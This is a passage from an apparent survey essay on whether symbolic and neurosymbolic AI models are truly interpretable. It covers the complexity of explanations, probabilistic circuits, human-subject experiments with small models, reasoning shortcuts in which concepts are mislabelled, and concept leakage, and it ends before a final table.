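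A question about the whole model can be as hard as one about a single applicant. For example, an auditor might ask whether an applicant's sex can ever change the decision. For a single tree, a computer can compare pairs of leaves with different predictions and check whether the paths to them conflict only over sex. For a vote among many trees, the question is NP-complete, because adding the condition "the applicant is a woman" to the formula above makes sex matter exactly when the other conditions leave someone out. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) extends the framework of Barceló and colleagues to such global questions and analyses them for trees, linear models and neural networks.

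### The cost of probabilistic inference

The models so far gave definite outputs and were hard only to explain. When the parts have probabilities, calculating the output can be hard too. Marra and colleagues point out that exact weighted model counting is #P-hard, and the wet lawn example shows why. Its formula has four variables and is true in seven of the 16 possible worlds. If every coin in the program were fair, each world would have a weight of 1/16, and the probability of wet grass would be 7/16. Multiplying that probability by 16 gives the number of worlds in which the formula is true. Any method that can calculate such probabilities can therefore also count these worlds, so it can't be faster than the best counting method.

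Shapley values allow the same trick. For an applicant who gets the loan, Bassan and colleagues use the identity

number of possible applicants who get the loan = 2ⁿ × (1 − sum of her Shapley values),

where n is the number of facts. For the bank, this gives 8 × (1 − 3/6) = 4, which is right, since four of the eight possible applicants have at least two points in their favour.

### Treewidth and circuits

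The main reply is to restrict how the parts can be connected. Take an invented network in which flu can cause a high temperature and a cough. Flu has probability 0.1. A high temperature has probability 0.8 with flu and 0.1 without, and a cough has probability 0.7 with flu and 0.2 without. The probability of both symptoms is

0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.056 + 0.018 = 0.074.

Once we know whether the patient has flu, the symptoms are independent, so a computer can sum over each symptom separately. With 20 symptoms, the full joint distribution has 2²¹ = 2,097,152 entries, but 40 short sums are enough, two per symptom: one with flu and one without.

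*Treewidth* measures how far a network allows such savings. Roughly, it is the largest number of variables that a computer has to keep track of together when it sums variables out in the best possible order. The flu network has a treewidth of 1 however many symptoms it includes, and so does a chain of a thousand variables in which each depends only on the one before. A square grid of 20 by 20 variables has a treewidth of 20. With the standard methods, the time for exact inference grows exponentially with the treewidth, but only in proportion to the number of variables if the treewidth stays fixed.

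Another approach is to do the hard computation once and store the result as a *probabilistic circuit*, a diagram of additions and multiplications that represents a joint distribution. Each variable has a switch for each of its values. To find the probability of a high temperature, we turn off the switch for a normal temperature and leave the others on, and the circuit computes 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17. Turning off "no flu" as well gives 0.08, the probability of flu and a high temperature together. From these two passes through the circuit, we get the probability of flu given a high temperature, 0.08 / 0.17 = 0.47.

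This shortcut requires two properties. The branches of every addition must cover the same variables, which makes the circuit *smooth*. The branches of every multiplication must have no variables in common, which makes it *decomposable* (in a different sense from Lipton's). Suppose two multiplied branches both depend on x, with values 1 and 2 in one branch and 3 and 4 in the other. The correct sum is 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 11, but summing each branch separately gives (1 + 2) × (3 + 4) = 21. The separate sums give the right answer if the branches have no variables in common.

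With both properties, a computer can find the probability of any combination of values, or of some values given others, in time proportional to the size of the circuit. However, the circuit can be exponentially large. Chen and Zhao (2026) note in *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits* that this reflects the difficulty of exact inference and is not a defect of the method. Reusing the same circuit for many queries can still reduce the total computation considerably.

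Marra and colleagues warn against concluding that symbolic methods in general cannot scale. Users can settle for guaranteed bounds, such as those from the variant of DPNL that stops early. They can also run large circuits on graphics processors, which saves time but does not shrink the circuits. For protein design, researchers have trained models on samples with several thousand interacting amino acids by replacing the shared normalising constant with local calculations. As with A-NeSI, explanations based on this approximation may not be exact.

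### Neural probabilistic circuits

*Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a circuit as the readable half of an image classifier. A neural network first estimates a few attributes of the image, such as the colour, shape, symbol and text of a traffic sign. The circuit stores how likely each combination of attributes and class is. The model finds the probability of a class by summing over all combinations of attribute values, as in the two-step design that Barbiero and colleagues propose.

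The circuit can come from data or from rules that people write. One rule might be that a red circle with a slash means "no entry". In a circuit built from rules, each rule becomes one multiplication, and a single addition at the top combines the rules, weighted by how often they occur in the data. A person can read such a circuit as a list of rules with frequencies.

Chen and colleagues compared both versions with an ordinary neural network and with a *concept bottleneck model*, which predicts named concepts and usually combines them in a linear layer. *Neural Probabilistic Circuits* reports these accuracies, in per cent:

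| Model | Digit addition | Traffic signs | Faces (127 classes) | Animals (50 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 99.1 | 99.9 | 37.0 | 93.4 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 98.6 | 99.8 | 16.6 | 82.3 |
| Circuit learned from data | 99.2 | 99.9 | 33.7 | 87.3 |
| Circuit built from rules | 99.2 | 99.9 | 31.7 | 68.5 |

On digits and traffic signs, the circuits lose no accuracy compared with the ordinary network. On animals, the learned circuit scores about 6 points lower than the network. The circuit built from rules, which is the easiest to read, scores about 25 points lower.

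Chen and colleagues also prove that the error of the whole model is at most the sum of the errors of the separate attributes plus twice the error of the circuit. Each error measures the distance between an estimated distribution and the true one, on a scale from 0 to 1. If four attributes each had an error of 0.02 and the circuit had an error of 0.05, the total error would be at most 0.18. This is a rare case in which measuring the parts gives a guarantee about the whole. The guarantee assumes that the attributes contain everything in the image that matters for the class, and that they are independent of each other once the image is known. It also concerns only accuracy, so it does not show that a person can follow the combination.

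The circuit makes only some questions quick to answer. A user might want to know which combination of attribute values contributed most to a prediction, but finding it is hard in general for smooth and decomposable circuits. The special circuits that make it easy can represent fewer distributions. Chen and colleagues tried every combination, which was feasible because their tasks had between two and five attributes. Four attributes with ten values each have 10,000 combinations, and eight have 100 million. The sum that gives the prediction, written out in full, has one term for each combination.

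Chen and Zhao extend the design to handle corrections by experts. When a doctor corrects one concept in a typical concept bottleneck model, the estimates for the others don't change, so learning that a patient smokes would not raise the estimate for lung cancer. Chen and Zhao therefore build the circuit from a causal graph. In the flu example, observing a high temperature raises the probability of flu from 0.1 to 0.47. If a sauna raised the patient's temperature, the probability should stay at 0.1. To get this result, the computer sets every entry in the temperature table to 1, which removes the influence of flu on temperature, and then runs the circuit as usual.

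The exact effect of a correction also depends on how the image relates to the attributes, a relationship that neither the network nor the circuit represents. Chen and Zhao approximate the effect by multiplying the network's estimates by those from the causal circuit, much as PoE-World multiplies the predictions of its experts. The final prediction after a correction is therefore approximate, even though the circuit's own calculation is exact.

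They tested the model against five others on five datasets. All six performed similarly on ordinary test images. The causal version was substantially more accurate, for any number of corrected attributes, on images that had been distorted, altered to cause errors, or stripped of a misleading correlation. However, it needs a causal graph with no hidden common causes, which someone has to supply or learn from data.

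### Worst cases and actual models

A proof that a question is coNP-complete for some kind of model shows that hard examples exist and that they get harder as the models grow, but it doesn't show how hard the question is for a particular model. The three-rule list for predicting arrests has the form of an OR of ANDs. These questions are in general as hard for that form as for neural networks, but anyone can answer them for this list in a minute. Barceló and colleagues mention the focus on worst cases as a limitation of their work.

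Larger models can also be easier to explain in practice than the theorems suggest. According to Marra and colleagues, programs that search for solutions to logical formulas can handle problems with millions of variables. Researchers have translated tree ensembles into such formulas and used these programs to find explanations that are guaranteed to be correct. But a program that usually finishes in a second may take days for another applicant, which is a problem for a bank that has to explain every refusal.

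The measure also depends on how the model is written down. Any ensemble of trees can be converted into a single tree, and most of the questions then take time polynomial in the size of that tree, but the tree may be exponentially larger than the ensemble. One sentence fully describes the alarm that goes off when an odd number of 20 rules fire, but a tree for it needs 1,048,576 leaves.

These results are better evidence that a model is hard for people to understand than that it is easy. If computers cannot reliably determine whether some facts suffice for a decision, people with pencil and paper cannot either, unless they notice a regularity in that particular model. In such cases the strong reading of Premise 2 fails even with a computer's help. But a model is not understandable just because a computer can analyze it quickly. A computer could calculate the Shapley values for a tree with a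 million leaves that nobody will ever read. It could also correctly report that the smallest sufficient set for the alarm is all 20 facts, which would not help a nurse understand how the alarm works.

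## How well people follow interacting parts

The strong reading of Premise 2 is about a person with limited time and memory, so proofs about computing time cannot settle it. To test it, researchers have to give people a model and mark their answers. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) note in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* that many papers on interpretable models include no such test, and others only compare a new method with older ones. *What makes classification trees comprehensible* adds that learning algorithms that account for comprehensibility at all usually use size as the measure.

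The experiments below mainly measured how well people could work out what a small model predicts, foresee what it will do with another input, and notice when it is wrong. A model that helped people with one of these did not always help with the others.

### Working out a single prediction

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 people recruited through Prolific to run a decision tree, a logistic regression and a very small neural network by hand. The data were artificial, with two to five inputs labelled only by letters, so nobody could draw on knowledge of the subject. For the regression and the network, people followed a worksheet that set out each multiplication and addition.

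Each person first worked out a yes-or-no answer for one input. Slack and colleagues then changed the input slightly and asked for the new answer. People could still see their earlier calculation but had no fresh worksheet. The results cover the 930 people who passed an attention check and said that they had really tried:

| Model | First answer correct | Answer after the change correct | Both correct |
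|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Small neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Even with the tree, almost a quarter of people got the first answer wrong. With the network, their answers after the change were statistically no better than guessing.

A logistic regression has no interactions in its score, because it adds one contribution per input. A tree usually has many, because each question matters only for the cases that reach it. People still did better with the tree, so interactions are not the only thing that makes a model hard to follow. In models of this size, the arithmetic may matter more. Slack and colleagues also suspect that some people never understood the two tasks that involved calculation.

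The experiment compared different kinds of model by counting the operations a computer performs for one prediction. Each question in a tree takes three operations: looking up the input, checking whether the case has reached a leaf, and choosing a branch. Two more operations follow at the end, so a path with 5 questions takes 17 and one with 10 takes 32. People took longer as the count rose, and with trees they also made more mistakes. Accuracy showed no clear trend for regressions or networks. People consistently failed with the largest networks, which took more than 100 operations, and some spent over half an hour on the task. No tree or regression in the experiment was that large, so we can't tell whether the length of the calculation or the type of model caused the failures.

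The count covers only one calculation, so the earlier tree, with 20 questions on every path and about a million leaves, would score just 62.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested the effects of a model's size and its visibility separately. In four experiments with 3,800 people in total, participants estimated the prices of flats on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear model. In the first experiment, everyone saw the same eight facts about each flat, but the model used either two of them or all eight, and its weights were either visible or hidden. The model's predictions were the same for everyone on all but one of the test flats. Participants had to guess each prediction before seeing it.

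The people who saw two weights, $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, made the best guesses. Those who saw all eight weights made the worst guesses, even compared with people who saw no weights. The model with eight weights only adds up eight contributions, each easy to explain, but most people apparently could not combine them in their heads.

Individual parts may also have caused some of the trouble. The larger model had a negative weight for the total number of rooms, because bedrooms and bathrooms already had their own weights. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think this may have confused people or looked like a mistake. As with the weight on flu vaccination, readers can only make sense of this weight by considering the other inputs.

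### Length, new concepts and repeated conditions

Lage and colleagues tested which kinds of complexity make rules slow to read. They ran six online experiments with 150 people each, using decision sets about invented aliens, so nobody could know the answers beforehand. Three experiments concerned the aliens' taste in food and three the medicines they needed, with rules of the same logical structure. The results cover only the 52 to 70 people per experiment who passed the practice questions.

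Some of the decision sets defined a new concept, meaning a combination of conditions that several rules could use. The table gives the average time that each addition cost people who answered correctly:

| Addition to the decision set | Food | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 s | 1.2 s |
| One more term in the conclusions | 1.6 s | 2.4 s |
| One more concept | 5.9 s | 6.0 s |
| One more repetition of a condition | 0.9 s | 1.9 s |

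New concepts clearly slowed people down in both settings. Added length slowed them significantly in only one setting, and repetition did not slow them significantly in either. None of these additions made answers significantly less accurate. Lage and colleagues had told people to put accuracy before speed, and they believe this is why most of the difficulty showed up as slower answers.

People answered faster when the rules spelled out a combination of concepts each time than when the rules defined it once and then used its name. The difference was about 8 seconds in the food setting and 13 seconds in the medical one. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), the accompanying technical report, had predicted the opposite. An earlier version of the research, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), also found that people seemed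 to prefer one complex line to several simple ones that each defined a concept for the next.

This matters for the proposal by Barbiero and colleagues to split a long table into many small steps. In the earlier example, combining 20 concepts two at a time took 19 steps and produced a new concept at each one. At six seconds per new concept, that would add almost two minutes to every question, though Lage and colleagues never tested more than five new concepts. DreamCoder's learned functions could slow readers in the same way. Familiar concepts may not, since Lage and colleagues cite a study of logic programs in which people were sometimes faster when they recognised the intermediate terms.

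The findings also suggest that designers should worry less about overlap between rules and more about length and new concepts. The evidence concerns conditions that appear in several rules, which require at most a second look. If two rules apply to the same case but give different answers, the reader has to work out which one takes precedence, and that could take much longer.

### Foreseeing what happens when an input changes

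Lage and colleagues also asked people whether replacing one fact about the alien would change a recommendation's correctness. People took about 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer these questions than to make simple predictions, and they generally answered fewer correctly.

In the experiment by Slack and colleagues, changing the input did not affect people's accuracy with the tree, perhaps because they could trace another path. With the network, accuracy fell from 60% to 54%. A small change in one input passes through every later sum, so a reader has to redo much of the calculation to be sure of the result.

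People can learn a very small model well enough to anticipate its predictions. In a pilot for one of the experiments with flats, participants estimated each price before seeing the model's prediction. Those who had been shown the model's two weights with earlier flats gave estimates closer to its prediction than other participants did. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that these participants had learned the weights and were using them to estimate prices.

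### Describing a model in general

Lakkaraju and colleagues came closest to testing whether people understand a whole model when they compared decision sets with ordered rule lists. They recruited 47 Stanford students from a data mining course. Each student saw either a decision set with about a dozen rules or an ordered list of about the same length. Both models were trained on the same medical records, and the list was built with the method Letham and colleagues had used to predict strokes.

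The students answered ten yes-or-no questions about whether a few given facts were enough to be certain that a patient had a particular disease. They also wrote two short descriptions of everyone whom the model would diagnose with some disease:

| | Decision set | Ordered list |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions answered correctly | 97% | 82% |
| Time per question | 28 s | 36 s |
| Descriptions correct | 81% | 17% |
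| Time per correct description | 113 s | 397 s |
| Words per correct description | 31 | 121 |

The students who read the list did fairly well on the yes-or-no questions, but five out of six of their descriptions were wrong. One of their most common mistakes was to overlook the hidden negations, so they tended to describe the list as if it were a decision set, with each rule standing by itself. These students knew how "else if" works, and each line was short enough to understand at a glance, so their errors are good evidence that people can read every rule in a model and still misunderstand the whole.

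The comparison does not isolate the effect of rule order, because the two models also contained different rules and made different predictions. The researchers who ran the test had also designed the decision sets. Across their datasets, 14% to 22% of cases needed the default or the tie-breaking score. The marking guideline that Lakkaraju and colleagues report requires a correct account of all the rules for a disease but does not mention ties, so a student could probably get full marks without noticing that one rule sometimes overrides another.

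### Noticing a model's mistakes

People often want a readable model so that they can catch its errors. To test whether readability helps, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ended their first experiment with unusual flats, including an invented one with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms raised the prediction by $700,000. A sensible buyer would pay much less for them in such a small flat. The value of a bathroom depends on the number of bedrooms, but the model had no term for this interaction.

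People who saw the weights corrected the model less than people who did not, so their own estimates were worse. The same happened in a second experiment with prices scaled down to typical American levels. In both experiments, people without a model priced another unusual flat more accurately than people with one, although a model helped with ordinary flats.

Two further experiments looked for the reason. In the third, people estimated each price before they saw the model, and visible weights no longer made them worse at correcting it. In the fourth, some people got a warning that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning led them to correct the model more, and showing them the weights then made no significant difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the numbers had distracted people from the flat itself. People may also have stayed too close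 to their earlier guess of the model's prediction, which was higher if they knew the weights.

But the visible weights were useful to the researchers, who could see that the model would overvalue bathrooms and invented the flat to exploit this. Caruana and colleagues likewise found the problem with asthma by looking at one term of their pneumonia model. In both cases, people who knew the subject were looking for faults in the model. For someone using the model to price one flat after another, the experiments suggest that a short warning about an odd case may help more than a view of all the weights.

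Readability did not make people rely on the model more when it was right. On ordinary flats, people shown a model with two visible weights followed its predictions no more closely than people shown one with eight hidden weights. Both groups would have done better on average if they had accepted the predictions.

### Explaining away in people's judgements

Psychologists have used much smaller models, often with only three variables, to study probabilistic interactions. In *Do Markov Violations and Failures of Explaining Away Persist with Experience?*, Rottman and Hastie (2015) tested whether people explain away one cause when they learn of another. Most earlier experiments described the causes only in words, so participants could not know how strong the causes were.

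Rottman and Hastie therefore showed 51 students a diagram of two causes and one effect, followed by 32 cases, one at a time. The variables were quantities in the body, such as the absorption of water, and each was either high or low. The two causes were independent, and each was high in half the cases. The effect was high in half of the cases with one high cause, in three quarters of those with two, and in none of those without any. The students earned eight cents for every correct answer. Their average estimates for one cause, given that the effect was high, were:

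| What the student knew about the other cause | Correct probability | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| It was high | 60% | 70% |
| Nothing | 71% | 59% |
| It was low | 100% | 69% |

Learning that the other cause was high should have lowered the students' estimate by 11 percentage points, but their estimate rose by 11. The answer in the last row takes almost no calculation. The effect never occurred without a cause, so if one cause was absent, the other must have been present. The students gave 69%, about the same as when they knew that the other cause was high.

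The students understood that the two causes were independent. When they knew nothing about the effect, their estimates for one cause were 52% if the other was high and 51% if it was low. The correct answer was 50% in both cases. They made mistakes when they had to combine the causes' independence with the state of the effect.

The students also made the opposite mistake of using information they should have ignored. In a chain where X causes Y and Y causes Z, knowing Z adds nothing about X once Y is known. When Y was high, the correct probability that X was high was 75% whether Z was high or low, but the students gave 78% when Z was high and 59% when it was low. Across the different questions, 44 of the 51 students leaned this way. In other experiments, the gap between the two estimates has ranged from zero to about 20 percentage points. Reading a model one step at a time, as Barbiero and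 colleagues propose, therefore works only for readers who can ignore everything beyond a step's immediate neighbours.

In *Failures of explaining away and screening off*, Rehder and Waldmann attribute both errors to an associative bias they call the rich-get-richer principle. People with this bias judge a variable more likely to be present when others are present. In the lawn example, a reader with this bias might take a running sprinkler as a sign of rain.

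### Whether experience, time or tools help

The students did not explain away, even with the 32 cases and the payment. Rottman and Hastie mention that people did better in another version with more extreme probabilities, but still fell short. In their second experiment, 50 students predicted quantities on a scale from 0 to 100. With the effect held fixed, each extra point in one cause should have lowered the estimate for the other by 0.8 points. Most students lowered it, but by too little. The median reduction was 0.44 points, and only 5 of the 50 students lowered it by more than 0.8. Rottman and Hastie think that concrete mechanisms or very strong causes might also help.

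*Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure* lists failure to explain away as one of three known errors in causal reasoning tasks, and notes that people use irrelevant variables regardless of how they learned about the network. These errors may come from a lack of mental resources. In *A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning*, Rehder (2025) works with a theory called the mutation sampler, which holds that people reach the correct answer unless they lack the resources for the task, in which case they make systematic errors. The theory predicts conditions under which some of the errors should disappear. If the theory is right, giving readers more time or easier questions may help more than explaining each part of a network more clearly.

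The simplest tool is a program that calculates the probability. For a network as small as the lawn example, any computer can do this instantly, and the reader gets the right number. But a reader who can't predict even whether the probability will rise or fall has to rerun the program after every new piece of evidence, and is unlikely to notice if the program makes a mistake.

### The size of the tested models

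All these models were tiny. Lage and colleagues used at most ten lines, Lakkaraju and colleagues about a dozen rules, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues eight weights, and Rottman and Hastie three variables. By comparison, XCON had 6,200 rules, and PoE-World's model of *Montezuma's Revenge* has more than 4,000 lines of code.

Multiplying these results would not give a reliable estimate for systems of such sizes. At one second per line, a decision set as long as XCON would take an hour and 43 minutes per question. But a reader with a search function could skip most of the lines, and one who had to keep track of rules that trigger other rules might never finish. The participants were also mostly students or online workers with a few minutes of practice. Engineers who maintain a system for years would know it far better, although even XCON's maintainers found it increasingly hard to change.

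None of these experiments included a neurosymbolic predictor, whose users have to follow the logic and also judge whether the network picked the right symbols. Nor did any test people on each component separately and then on the whole model as the number of interacting components grew. Such an experiment could show at what size understanding the parts is no longer enough to understand the whole, and whether that limit depends on the number of parts or on how they are connected.

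People's failures with small models probably carry over to large ones better than their successes do. Someone who can follow 12 rules may not be able to follow 1,200. But people who misjudge two causes of one effect will face the same problem wherever that pattern occurs in a larger network. It occurs almost everywhere in a medical network, where many diseases share symptoms.

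## Whether the symbols mean what their names say

The people who estimated the prices of flats could trust that an input called "bathrooms" counted bathrooms. Premise 3 is that every symbol in a model likewise stands for what it is named after. This is hardly in doubt for some models, but others give almost perfect answers even though their symbols stand for the wrong things.

### Wentworth's argument from labels

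In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that names make symbolic models look more interpretable than they are. His example resembles the lawn network. The season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of these can wet the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery. His argument runs roughly as follows:

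1. The calculations use the graph and the numbers but not the names.
2. The same graph and code could therefore describe something else, such as how the season affects exercise and room temperature, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects work the next day.
3. Replacing every name with a random string leaves the content of the model unchanged, but the model then looks much less interpretable.
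4. Connecting names to the world may not be a causal model's job, but it is what interpretability is about. Researchers who find a neuron that reliably responds to trees have learned what that neuron stands for.
5. The corresponding task for a causal model is to delete the names and work out what each node stands for. People are no better at this than at interpreting neurons, and they cannot check a node called "tree" any more easily than a neuron.

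Wentworth adds that neural networks at least make our ignorance obvious, whereas a name like "sprinkler" can make people think they know what a node means.

Very little of the lawn network remains after the third step. Without names, it has two independent causes with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3, and an effect with a probability of 0, 0.9, 0.8 or 0.98, depending on which causes are present. Those six numbers could equally describe two infections and a fever, so nobody could tell from them that the model is about a lawn.

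### Meanings fixed by design

One objection is that the people who build a model by hand decide what its symbols mean. The gardener got her 0.9 by counting wet lawns on rainy days. Anyone who uses her network later looks out of the window and enters "yes" if it is raining. People use the name to decide what to enter, which connects the variable to rain even though the mathematics does not. Similarly, "diabetes" in a stroke score means diabetes because doctors enter a diagnosis there.

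For such models, Wentworth's first three steps are correct but the fifth is weak, because people have kept using the symbols' meanings all along and nobody needs to recover them. Premise 3 is then about as reliable as the data entry.

This defence does not cover symbols whose values come from training. The word "player" in PoE-World's code refers to whatever the object detector marks as a player, so a faulty detector changes what the code is about. A reviewer of Wentworth's essay made a similar distinction between today's hand-made models and much larger ones learned from data, though the size of the learned models is a separate issue.

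Neurosymbolic predictors fall in between. People name the symbols and write the rules, but a neural network learns when each symbol applies. A symbol's *grounding* is its link to the things in the world that it responds to. In the August 2026 version of their overview, Marconato and colleagues observe that people tend to assume the grounding is right because names and meanings match in ordinary logic programs. For digit addition, a programmer might define ten symbols for the left digit and ten for the right. The network could use each set for the other digit, and every sum would still be correct.

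### Reasoning shortcuts in digit addition

Marconato and colleagues call this kind of failure a *reasoning shortcut*, in which a predictor's answers are accurate and obey the rules, but its concepts have the wrong grounding. Their smallest example has two training cases. One shows a 4 and a 5 with the label 9, and the other shows a 3 and a 2 with the label 5. The network classifies each image separately and is trained without labels for the individual digits.

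It could learn to classify all four digits correctly. It could also learn this:

| Digit in the image | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's output | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The first case then gives 3 + 6 = 9 and the second gives 1 + 4 = 5, so both labels are right. Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 60 mappings produce the right labels. Only one of them is correct, and training on the labels can't distinguish it from the others.

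The error appears in new combinations of digits. Given a 2 and a 4, the network in the table would read them as 4 and 3 and answer 7.

More varied training data can help. If the data also includes a pair of 5s labelled 10, the network has to classify a 5 as 5, and therefore a 4 as 4. This leaves six mappings. Including a 5 and a 3 labelled 8 fixes the last two digits, leaving only the correct mapping.

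The full task, with every pair of digits, has no shortcuts if the same network classifies each image separately. Two 7s have to add up to 14, so the network must label a 7 as 7, and the same is true of every other digit. But a network that processes both images at once can still swap the left and right digits.

Weaker labels make the problem worse. Marra and colleagues describe a version with three images, in which the only training signal is that the first two digits must add up to the third. The network can satisfy this rule by classifying every image as 0, since 0 + 0 = 0.

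### Pedestrians, red lights and an ambulance

Shortcuts also affect BDD-OIA, a driving task that uses dashboard camera pictures. In a simplified version, the car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. The training labels record whether the car should stop but not why. A network that swaps the two concepts therefore gets every label right.

Now suppose that someone reuses this network in an ambulance. In an emergency, the ambulance may cross a red light but must still stop for pedestrians:

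| In the scene | Output of the swapped network | Ordinary car | Ambulance, correct concepts | Ambulance, swapped concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | neither | go | go | go |
| red light | pedestrian | stop | go | stop |
| pedestrian | red light | stop | stop | **go** |
| both | both | stop | stop | stop |

The ambulance's rules are correct and the program applies them correctly, but it drives at a pedestrian because the symbol "pedestrian" does not refer to pedestrians.

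Even in an ordinary car, swapping the concepts "pedestrian" and "red light" makes the explanations wrong. If the car stops for a pedestrian, the trace through the rules gives a red light as the reason, and a passenger who checks every step of the logic would find no mistake. Formal verification has the same weakness. An engineer might prove that the car always stops when the concept "pedestrian" is active, but with the concepts swapped, the proof only shows that it stops for red lights.

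Marconato and colleagues point out that shortcuts matter to anyone who wants to read the model or use its concepts for something else, though not to people who only want accurate labels on familiar data.

### Counting the remappings

Write g for the true concepts in an input, such as "red light, no pedestrian", and β(g) for the label that the rules derive from them. A *remapping* α assigns to each combination of true concepts the combination that the network outputs instead. It is a reasoning shortcut if it changes at least one combination, if the network can learn it, and if

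β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data.

The equation holds when the remapping leaves every training label unchanged. The number of learnable remappings that satisfy it, minus one for the correct mapping, measures how exposed a task is.

Suppose a network takes photographs of the two staircase switches as input, and its only training label is whether the light is on. The rule says that the light is on when exactly one switch is up, so two of the four switch combinations are "on" and two are "off". The network can map each "on" combination to either "on" combination and still get the label right, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 possible mappings. The same holds for "off". Together they give 4 × 4 = 16 remappings, of which 15 are shortcuts.

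This count already assumes that the training data contain all four combinations and no errors. More photographs would not help, because a shortcut gives the right label for every possible photograph. Complete and noiseless data remove shortcuts only if applying the rules to the wrong concepts produces at least one wrong label.

A network that has to process each switch separately can learn only one of the 15 shortcuts, which reverses up and down for both switches. It then gets both concepts wrong in every case but still always predicts the light correctly.

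If M combinations of concepts lead to the same label, they contribute a factor of Mᴹ to the count. Suppose a car may go only if it sees a green light, no red light and no pedestrian. One of the eight combinations then means "go" and seven mean "stop", so an unrestricted network has 7⁷ − 1 = 823,542 shortcuts. If every combination had its own label, there would be no shortcuts.

Counting shortcuts by hand soon becomes impossible, because ten yes-or-no concepts have 1,024 combinations and therefore 1,024¹⁰²⁴ conceivable remappings. The tool countrss, part of the shortcut benchmark library rsbench, translates the counting problem into a logical formula and estimates how many solutions the formula has. Designers can run it before training, though it assumes the network handles the concepts separately.

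The count measures how much room a task leaves for wrong concepts, not how likely a model is to learn them, since training may still happen to find the right mapping. Marconato and colleagues say it is hard to gauge how often shortcuts occur in real applications, but they cite many benchmarks on which predictors trained in the usual way learned shortcuts.

For probabilistic predictors, a count of zero guarantees that any network that fits the labels perfectly has also learned the right concepts on the kinds of input it was trained on. This rules out mixtures of wrong concepts too, because spreading probability over combinations of concepts with different labels cannot improve the fit. The proof assumes unlimited data in which each input has definite concepts and those concepts determine the label.

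### Shortcuts as a constraint problem

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, ask whether a set of rules leaves only one possible mapping. Suppose a network has four outputs that should stand for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3. The rules require the first and last to add up to 3, and the middle two to do the same. Even if each output must have a different digit, eight assignments satisfy the rules, including one that swaps 1 and 2.

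It seems natural to look for shortcuts by trying such swaps. Takemura and colleagues prove that a task without shortcuts must pass this test, meaning that no swap of two concepts turns one valid assignment into another. But passing the test is not enough. Their counterexample has three outputs that should stand for 0, 1 and 2, with two rules:

- The second output is one more than the first.
- The third output is one more than the second.

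Both rules use circular counting, so 0 follows 2. The valid assignments are (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1). Swapping any two digits in any of these breaks a rule, so the task passes the test. Yet it has two shortcuts, in which all three digits shift together by one or two places around the circle. The rules also link all the outputs, so the shortcuts do not come from a part of the problem that the rules leave separate.

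An auditor who tried every pairwise swap would wrongly approve this system. Takemura and colleagues instead use a logic solver that searches for any second assignment. They prove that deciding whether a task has no shortcuts is coNP-complete and that counting the shortcuts is #P-complete. So, as with explanations of ensembles, any fast method will probably fail on some cases.

Once the solver has found the alternatives, a few labels can eliminate them. In the circular example, one label is enough, because learning that the first output stands for 0 fixes the other two. In the example with four outputs, the same label leaves two of the eight assignments, and a second label eliminates one of those.

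The analysis mostly assumes that every output stands for a different concept, which training may not enforce. In one of the paper's examples, a network has to learn the digits 0 to 4 from the sums 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. If each digit must have a different output, only the correct assignment fits. If different digits may share an output, the network could also read 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2 and 3 respectively, or as 4, 1 and 2. The solver can search for such cases too, so an auditor should switch that option on unless the network's design rules out shared outputs.

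### Concept bottleneck models and leakage

A *concept bottleneck model*, which predicts named concepts and combines them in a final layer, avoids much of this ambiguity because people supply the correct value of each concept during training. Training therefore penalizes the model for calling a pedestrian a red light. Marra and colleagues note a drawback: someone has to choose a suitable vocabulary and usually has to label the data with it.

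Even a concept with the right grounding can carry information beyond what its name describes, which is called *leakage*. Suppose a model distinguishes two equally common species of bird using "yellow belly" as its only concept, and both species have yellow bellies. The network outputs 0.95 for the first species and 0.85 for the second, and the final layer chooses between them with a threshold of 0.9. Rounded to yes or no, the concept is correct for every bird. But the unrounded values also identify the species, which a reader would miss by taking them for degrees of confidence.

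*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as a model's accuracy minus the best accuracy achievable from the true concepts. In this example, knowing that a bird has a yellow belly does not help identify its species, so the best achievable accuracy is 50%. The model reaches 100%, so its leakage is 50 percentage points. The paper also explains why human corrections can make a model with leakage worse. If an expert corrects every 0.85 to 1, the model assigns all the birds to the first species, and its accuracy falls to 50%.

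Other definitions of leakage are based on information. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines *task leakage* as occurring when a predicted concept contains more information about the answer than the true concept does. In the example, the true concept contains none and the predicted one contains a full bit. *Inter-concept leakage* occurs when the value of one concept reveals information about another. For instance, the decimals in the value for "yellow belly" might reveal the length of the beak.

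*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs on both kinds, with one training run each:

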